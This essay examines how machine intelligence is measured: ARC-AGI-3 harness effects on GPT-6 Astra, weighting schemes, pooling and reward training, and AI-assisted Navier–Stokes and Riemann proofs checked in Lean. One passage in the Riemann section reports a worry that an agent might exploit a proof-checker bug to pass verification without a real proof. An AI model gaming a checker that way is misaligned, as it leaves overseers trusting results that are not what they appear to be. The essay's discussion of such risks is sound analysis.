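A worse difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This is harmless for most purposes, but here each bit of change halves or doubles a weight, so even a few bits can make a large difference.

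Suppose there are only two environments. Agent P scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Q scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the complexities are 1 and 3, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8:

P: 0.9/2 + 0.1/8 = 0.4625

Q: 0.2/2 + 0.9/8 = 0.2125

P comes out more than twice as intelligent. On another reference machine, the complexities might be 3 and 1:

P: 0.9/8 + 0.1/2 = 0.1625

Q: 0.2/8 + 0.9/2 = 0.475

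Now Q is almost three times as intelligent as P, although neither agent has changed at all.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, which Hutter helped devise, "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of reference machine. For any course of action that a computer can follow, they construct a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where an agent that departs from that course never receives another reward. An agent that follows the course then scores as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the course is to do nothing. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it was designed for, can score close to the minimum on a different one.

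Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are contrived, but point out that nobody has found a good test for whether a machine is natural. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't help, because measuring its simplicity means choosing another machine to measure it on.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a test by using random programs from one simple language as environments. The agents expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the language made no real difference. So the formula can rank simple agents, some of which do better than others in almost every environment. A person and a language model are more like P and Q, since each does well where the other does badly, so the choice of weights may decide which scores higher.

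The weights also make the score depend mostly on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, which leaves little room to describe a task like running a company.

### How fast a system learns

In 2019 François Chollet, the computer scientist behind the ARC-AGI tests, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote his definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing.

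Two chess programs might reach the same strength, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. Under the performance definition they are equally good at chess. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, unless its makers had built in a library of openings, an example of what he calls priors. He would also give more credit to a program that still won games very different from those it had practiced.

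ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the tests, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The games assume only very basic knowledge, so a system can't rely on having read about the subject. The organization behind the tests had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with that baseline, so the score reflects how much experience the system needs to learn a game.

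ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its better setup, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has this ability. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

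The count of actions starts when the game does, so it leaves out what each player learned beforehand, Astra from its training and a human tester from childhood and quite possibly a lot of video games. Chollet's definition requires us to take prior experience into account, but nobody knows how to measure a person's experience and a model's training in the same unit.

Whether a machine is more efficient than people also depends on which resource is counted. Astra used fewer actions than people did but cost much more. A single run of the test cost more than $17,000, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, and puts the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

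### The model or its software

GPT-6 Astra has two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

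The harness affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than on the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. The article also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

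OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a similar effect.

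The Provider Adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, because human testers kept their train of thought between moves. A person who forgot everything after each move except his notes would probably do badly, but we would blame his memory before we called him a slow learner. The adapter also gives the model no information about the games. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because companies' models are easier to compare when they all run under the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

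So the right setup depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing between models may want the Standard harness. Someone who wants to know what a machine can do in the world should test the model together with its software, because that is what people will run. But then the humans' tools matter too. In another setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games, while the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. A claim that a machine is superhuman at a task should therefore specify which tools each side had.

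### Squirrels and strawberries

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He objected that people picture intelligence like loudness, increasing from small animals to geniuses, with room above them for machines. If there were such a scale, he argued, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, and we can't. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but it is much less intelligent in other ways.

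Kelly also predicted that machines would exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This undermines his conclusion. If we can understand what it would mean for one entity to do everything we do better, then "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning, even if no such entity ever exists.

He based the prediction on the claim that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't match machines built for each job. That may be true, but a superhuman machine only has to beat people, who have trade-offs too. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it is a better calculator, map and clock than anything people carried in 1980, because engineers had so much more computing power to divide among the jobs. A general system can also hand a chess position to a chess engine. Kelly's better evidence is that two centuries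 after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This is a reason to think that an all-round superhuman machine is unlikely, or at least will be slow to arrive, but it doesn't make the idea meaningless.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter would agree with most of this. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that combining performance across those goals and environments into one number requires arbitrary choices. Some "Model X" might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible Model Y would give a very different number. They also point out that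 intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale to measure it on.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. Their main example is image-recognition software, which may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have treated such errors as proof that the program doesn't understand what it is looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. They cite experiments suggesting that the programs respond consistently to features in the image that people can't see.

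On this view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant result, on an intelligence test or anywhere else, is good evidence about a machine's broader abilities. This is a problem for Wang's argument that an AI able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis could also automate AI research.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict, with less support, that people will probably keep some advantages as long as our minds are built differently from machines. A difference in design explains why machines have different weak points from ours, but not why they should stay worse than us in those areas. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected the number of actions to remain a dividing line between people and machines, but Astra has already crossed it.

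### Is anybody general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the dispute that followed. LeCun thinks people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, and he cited chess as something we are terrible at. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that no finite system can be good at everything, but said a brain could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess.

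Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors replied in February 2026 that what a brain could learn with unlimited time is irrelevant, because with real limits on time and memory we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots, and that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which in effect shows that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem is correct, but most possible problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody needs to solve them. One system can still beat another at all the problems people care about.

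The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what "general" means. Hassabis calls people general because of what they could learn in principle, while LeCun calls them specialized because of what they manage to learn in a lifetime. In place of AGI, LeCun's group proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also do useful things that we can't. In that respect, their goal is more ambitious than Hassabis's AGI, which only requires a machine to do pretty much any mental task that people can.

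You also can't tell from someone's opinion of the term how soon they expect the technology it describes. Hassabis defends the term, but he said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026), and he and LeCun agreed on that point.

More recently, LeCun has suggested that language models aren't intelligent at all, because he sees intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training. The Decoder reports that he cited a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. This is close to Chollet's view. By that standard, a model that works out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is at least a partial success.

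### Grading a machine as an educated adult

If people are the standard, researchers can give machines the tests psychologists use on people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They start from a theory, based on a century of statistical work on test scores, that divides human thinking into broad abilities. They take ten of these, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each 10 percent of the total score.

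GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information.

Counting the ten abilities equally and taking an ordinary average are both choices. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that great strength in mathematics then makes up for having no long-term memory. He recalculated GPT-5's total from the same ten abilities using different kinds of average:

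| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58% |
| Fourati's own measure, which covers a range of averages | 24% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the tenth root) | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (stricter still about weak scores) | 0% |

Fourati's ordinary average is a point higher than the published score. The 16 percent isn't very meaningful, because multiplying by a true zero gives zero, and Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a tiny number. These are in effect Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y. Someone who wants help with an essay can ignore the missing memory, but someone who wants a colleague for the next two years can't, so there is no reason to expect one average to suit both.

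All the averages give a total of 100 percent to a system that scores 100 percent on every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring the machine to match people across the whole profile of abilities. On that reading, the systems from 2025 fail regardless of their average.

But this score can't show that a machine is superhuman. Mathematics contributes at most 10 percent to the total, whether the machine matches an educated adult or outperforms every living mathematician.

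### Better at everything

A machine could surpass human intelligence even if intelligence has no single scale, because the two can be compared task by task. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from CITP, a policy center at Princeton, illustrates this with baseball. Playing center field takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major league center fielder is better at it than the writer because they beat him at every one of those skills.

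Suppose humans and two machines get these scores on three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 20 |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 62 |

If the tasks count equally, System A averages about 68 and beats the humans. If the third task counts for 60 percent and the others for 20 percent each, its weighted average is 49 and it loses to them. So whether A is "smarter than humans" depends on the weights, as Kelly would say.

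System B leads the humans by 10, 5 and 2 points on the three tasks. Its overall lead is a weighted average of those numbers, so it is at least 2 points whatever the weights. Mathematicians say that B dominates the humans. With equal weights, A still has a higher average score than B, whose average is about 66, even though only B outscores the humans on every task.

This comparison doesn't need the same units for each task. We could time the first task in seconds and use chess ratings for the second, because all that matters is who did better at each. However, many pairs can't be ranked this way, including System A and the humans. Even if nobody can rank a cheetah against an elephant, an animal that was better than both at running, lifting and every other physical feat would be more athletic than either, and we could know this without a unit of athleticism.

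The usual definitions of superintelligence, like Soares's, compare machines with people task by task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote two of them. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Because both definitions make task-by-task comparisons, Kelly's objection doesn't show that they are incoherent.

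Someone still has to decide which humans belong in the top row. Hendrycks and colleagues would put a well-educated adult there, and Soares would put the best person at each task. Schmidt's definition would require all of humanity working together. ARC Prize used the median tester among those who finished a level, so Astra's result means it did better than a typical player, but not necessarily better than the best one.

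Taking the word "every" literally also causes a problem. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate, because for any behavior one can define an environment that rewards only that behavior and punishes everything else. For instance, if the right answer to each quiz question is whatever your grandmother would say, no machine could do better than she would. So the claim needs a limited list of tasks, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all" and "of interest".

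Such qualifications make the weights matter again, though less than before. If System B scored 59 on the third task, someone would have to decide whether that task was important enough to count. The answer also depends on how finely one divides the list, since a machine might be superhuman at writing verse and still lose to people at one rhyme scheme. These choices would matter less if scores on different tasks usually rose and fell together, because one would then reach the same verdict with most lists.

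### Who keeps the score?

A reader who commented on the Princeton reply accepted the baseball example but doubted that it applied to intelligence. He wrote that we know which skills a center fielder needs and can measure them quite objectively, and he asked whether the same was true of intelligence. System B is better than the humans only if someone can establish those scores, which is difficult when no human can judge the answers.

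People can sometimes score a task they can't do themselves. For example, they can check a checkmate or a formal proof that they couldn't have found. Finding the two primes whose product is a given 300-digit number may take a huge computation, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. In these cases, people can tell when a machine is far better than they are at the task.

Other answers can be checked only by waiting. A drug trial takes years, and proving superhuman skill at forecasting elections takes many elections. Advice about how to run a country for the next fifty years is even harder to check, because nobody can rerun history with the advice that was rejected. If experts instead vote for the answer they find more convincing, the score may measure persuasiveness as much as quality.

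Looking for contradictions can reveal some of a machine's bad answers, even to people without expertise. If it puts the chance of a war within five years at 70 percent and the chance of the same war within ten years at 60 percent, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong. But a machine can also be consistently wrong, so passing this check doesn't show that its forecasts are good.

When no such check is available, a machine's answer can still be better than any human's, but nobody would be able to tell. People would probably fall back on the machine's record elsewhere, and trust its economic plan because its proofs had been correct. Correct proofs are only modest evidence that a person is good at economics, and they are weaker evidence for a machine whose strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

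## Can a machine trained on human work surpass humans?

A language model learns from what people have written, so one might expect it to be no better than they are. This argument can be made exact. In the first stage of training, the penalty is lowest when the model gives each possible next word the probability with which people write it. If the training text consisted of games by weak chess players, a perfect predictor would leave its queen undefended about as often as they do, so it would play about as badly. If AI is a mash-up of human work, as Lanier thinks, such a limit seems natural.

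But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If someone writes down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, a reader can predict the primes only by factoring the product, which is far harder than multiplying. In a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky similarly noted that much text reports things the writer didn't think up, such as the results of an experiment. So in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, perfect prediction would take more than human ability. No model comes close to that, though, and machines that have surpassed the people they learned from have mostly done so in other ways.

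### Pooling many judgments

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how a group can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

So the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98 percent of the time, because independent mistakes rarely add up to 51 votes.

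Pooling helps less when the judges share mistakes. Suppose they all learned from one textbook that gives the wrong answer to 20 percent of the questions, and they all repeat its errors. On the other questions, each judge is independently right 75 percent of the time, so each is still right 60 percent of the time overall. The majority of 101 judges gets nearly all of those other questions right, but its overall accuracy can't exceed 80 percent, however many judges are added. On questions that mislead most people, pooling lowers accuracy. If each judge is independently right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

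A language model's predictions pool many writers in a similar way. The software that picks the next word has a setting called the temperature, T, which converts the model's probabilities p into new ones, q:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the software almost always picks the most likely option. Suppose that in a chess position 40 percent of weak players find the good move, while 25, 20 and 15 percent make three different blunders. A model that predicts these players perfectly would play the good move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 99 percent of the time at 0.1.

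Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tried this with real games. They trained a network to predict moves from game transcripts, and at low temperature it sometimes played better than every player in its data. This refuted the claim that an imitator can never beat the people it imitates. The method worked with games by amateurs rated up to 1,000 or 1,300, but not when the limit was 1,500, apparently because those games were less varied and so contained fewer differing mistakes for the network to cancel out. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, and it was never a route to superhuman chess, which engines had reached decades earlier.

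Pooling also combines the strengths of different people. A model can answer questions about both tax law and kidney disease, and few people know both well. Pooling is less useful for an unsolved problem, since a vote among people who can't solve it won't produce a solution, although combining one person's idea with another's might.

### Practice against a checkable result

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without seeing a single human game. Silver and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2018. They gave it the rules and let it play millions of games against itself. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a, along with a forecast v of the result. A search then uses the network to look several moves ahead, and it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

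(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. (The full formula has another term, which keeps the network's numbers small.) The first part improves the network's forecasts, and the second moves its choices toward those of the search. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better choices to copy.

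In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Human skill couldn't limit it, because its training feedback came from the rules of chess rather than from human games.

Reward training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, applies the same idea to language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that went straight from text prediction to reward training, with no training on human-written solutions in between. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Pooling its answers, by taking the most common of 64 attempts at each question, raised the score further to 86.7 percent.

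There is good reason to doubt that reward training gives models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reward training. The reward-trained models did better with one try at each problem, but with hundreds of tries the original models solved at least as many problems, and often more. In these experiments, reward training seems to have made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

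Greater reliability can still make new results possible. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right half the time is arguably capable of every step, but it will finish the proof only about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish it in about 37 percent of attempts.

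Practice has a narrower reach than pooling, because it needs a quick and reliable score, which many tasks lack.

### Speed and number

A machine that is no better than a person at any single step can still get further by taking more steps. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of roughly 10,000 agents, running at once on an unreleased model, reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion words and word fragments, which would take a person typing day and night thousands of years.

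Ten thousand copies of one model are a bit like judges who learned from the same textbook. Apparently to counter this similarity, OpenAI's staff gave different groups of copies different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. They then used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion words and word fragments used on all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the real cost of the unreleased model OpenAI used is unknown.

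Fast thinking speeds up a project only as far as the project consists of thinking. If a share p of the work is thinking and a machine does that part s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go. If 99 percent of a project is thinking, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster finishes it about 91 times as fast. If a drug project is 10 percent thinking and 90 percent waiting for trials, even instant thinking makes it only about 11 percent faster. Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, and a program can check the results, so machines will probably surpass people there before they do in medicine or politics.

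### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is a good test of whether human ability is a ceiling, because no one can have put the solution in the training data. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a weaker test, because the mathematicians who wrote its research-level problems for Epoch AI, a research group, know the answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, and that in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. By then Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set. The grading checks only final answers, not the reasoning. The result probably shows that Astra has more breadth than any one mathematician, but not that it can do what mathematicians together can't.

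The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, many of them still open. People can easily overstate an AI's success on them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. The search was useful, but it produced no new solutions. In 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine, an internal OpenAI model found a clever solution to an Erdős problem from 1946. Someone has to check that proofs like this are new as well as correct.

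### The Navier–Stokes claim

In modern notation, the equations for a fluid of constant density are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, all per unit of mass. The condition on the right says that the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, asked whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's agents described a fluid at rest that a smooth force sets spinning in a vortex, which gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The official problem accepts a breakdown with such a force as an answer, though this leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no force at all.

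Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces much of the idea behind the AI's solution to two mathematicians in Madrid, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser Diego Córdoba. They had learned to stack infinitely many smooth flows so that the combined flow breaks down, but the combined force was rough. The missing step was to keep the force smooth, which requires the enormous terms in the equation to cancel almost exactly. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone expected this to be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved.

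OpenAI had also started work because of a rumor that others had succeeded. Those others were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used AI models, including OpenAI's, on related problems. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve the model. If it did, the model may have learned from material closer to the answer than published mathematics was.

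Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that the result has been confirmed in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR also believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said three days after the announcement that the problem had "apparently" been settled. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a further Navier–Stokes result, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it yet.

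### What a computer check covers

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms. It can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless Lean version that also allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

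This matters for the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45 percent came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. The Xena Project looked at 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. As of November 12, nobody had systematically tested the rest, although the Xena Project had no reason to expect failures. So 722 is the number of claims, and nobody yet knows how many are correct.

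### The Riemann proof

Mathematicians have checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis much more thoroughly. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes in a complex number s, a number with two parts, and returns another. It says that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The positions of these zeros determine how much the count of prime numbers differs from the best simple estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the difference is about as small as possible.

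Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The code proves the hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that definition more than a year earlier, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed and that two independently written kernels accepted the complete proof. Sutherland's log also shows that the "generalized" hypothesis in the announcement covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

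A kernel can have bugs, and AI models have become good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls some people worrying that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though he had not seen an agent try this unasked. One of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof was Breitner's own con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof on November 21. Two slower checks were still running the next day, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

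So there is very little doubt left that the proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls it "found and formally verified" but expects that people will need long, hard work to understand it. The prize is still some way off, because the institute's rules require a solution to survive at least two years of scrutiny after publication and win general acceptance, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

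The credit is hard to divide between Alpöge and Claude. In his note, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he admitted his command of some of the mathematics was limited, and that he credited Claude with choosing the length of one chain of constructions in the argument. But he also steered the work for months. People may not have been far behind. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI, and *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former adviser found it credible.

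The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who thinks that what Claude and Alpöge produced isn't mathematics. She compares it to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter, which has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her objection is fair if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. But the result is a better measure of how much a machine can achieve, and Claude and Alpöge did produce a proof.

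A system trained on human work has helped to prove results that no human had proved, so human knowledge at the time of training doesn't limit what such a system can help to discover, at least in mathematics. People might still have found the proofs themselves, and in both famous cases they contributed ideas and direction.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. In his example, a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organized so well that together they far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly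 smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

OpenAI's 10,000 agents are a small advance toward collective superintelligence, and their pace is a small advance toward speed superintelligence. Their result isn't clear evidence of quality superintelligence, since the agents may have reached it through an enormous number of ordinary steps. Bostrom thinks this matters less than it seems, because a system with any one of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

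Minds much faster than ours seem possible. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Brains also have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Our brains evolved to a size and speed that suited our ancestors, and it would be a strange coincidence if those were also the physical limits.

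### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued that the machine he described in 1965 could design an even better one, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" and called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it deliberately. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Having a child produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because nobody can improve the method to produce a much smarter child. He expects that whatever method produces human-level AI will be extendible, and that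 people will soon extend it. Training fits the definition quite well, because engineers can enlarge the network, train it more or let it run longer.

To argue that machines could go from slightly above human level to far above it, Chalmers must also assume that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds, each generation can improve on its predecessor by as large a factor as before, and the gains compound. He allows that a disaster or a decision not to continue, for example, could stop the process.

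Pinker and Kelly would ask what "an increase in intelligence" means if there is no single scale. Chalmers anticipated this objection, and says the argument works with any ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, as long as other abilities we care about increase too. Skill at AI research might be such an ability, but Chalmers doesn't answer the factual question of whether other abilities would increase with it.

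### Is it impossible?

In March 2019 Chalmers and Dennett discussed "Is Superintelligence Impossible?" at an Edge event in Brooklyn. They had disagreed about consciousness for decades, but neither thought superintelligence was impossible. Dennett doubted whether anyone would or should build it. In an essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), he argued that we need intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

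In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that it is impossible to engineer a machine with general human-level intelligence. They say human intelligence comes from the brain and nervous system, a complex system that constantly changes, takes in energy and responds to its context. In their view, no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behavior, and a computer can only run mathematical models. They accept that machines can excel at narrow tasks.

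Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model a brain, it doesn't follow that machines can't surpass humans. Airliners outfly birds, although no engineer has a complete model of a bird. Training doesn't start from a model of the brain either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the situations people deal with, such as conversations, are also products of complex systems, so past data is a poor guide to new cases. In a 2019 paper, they argued on these grounds that machine learning could not be extended to human dialogue in its full generality.

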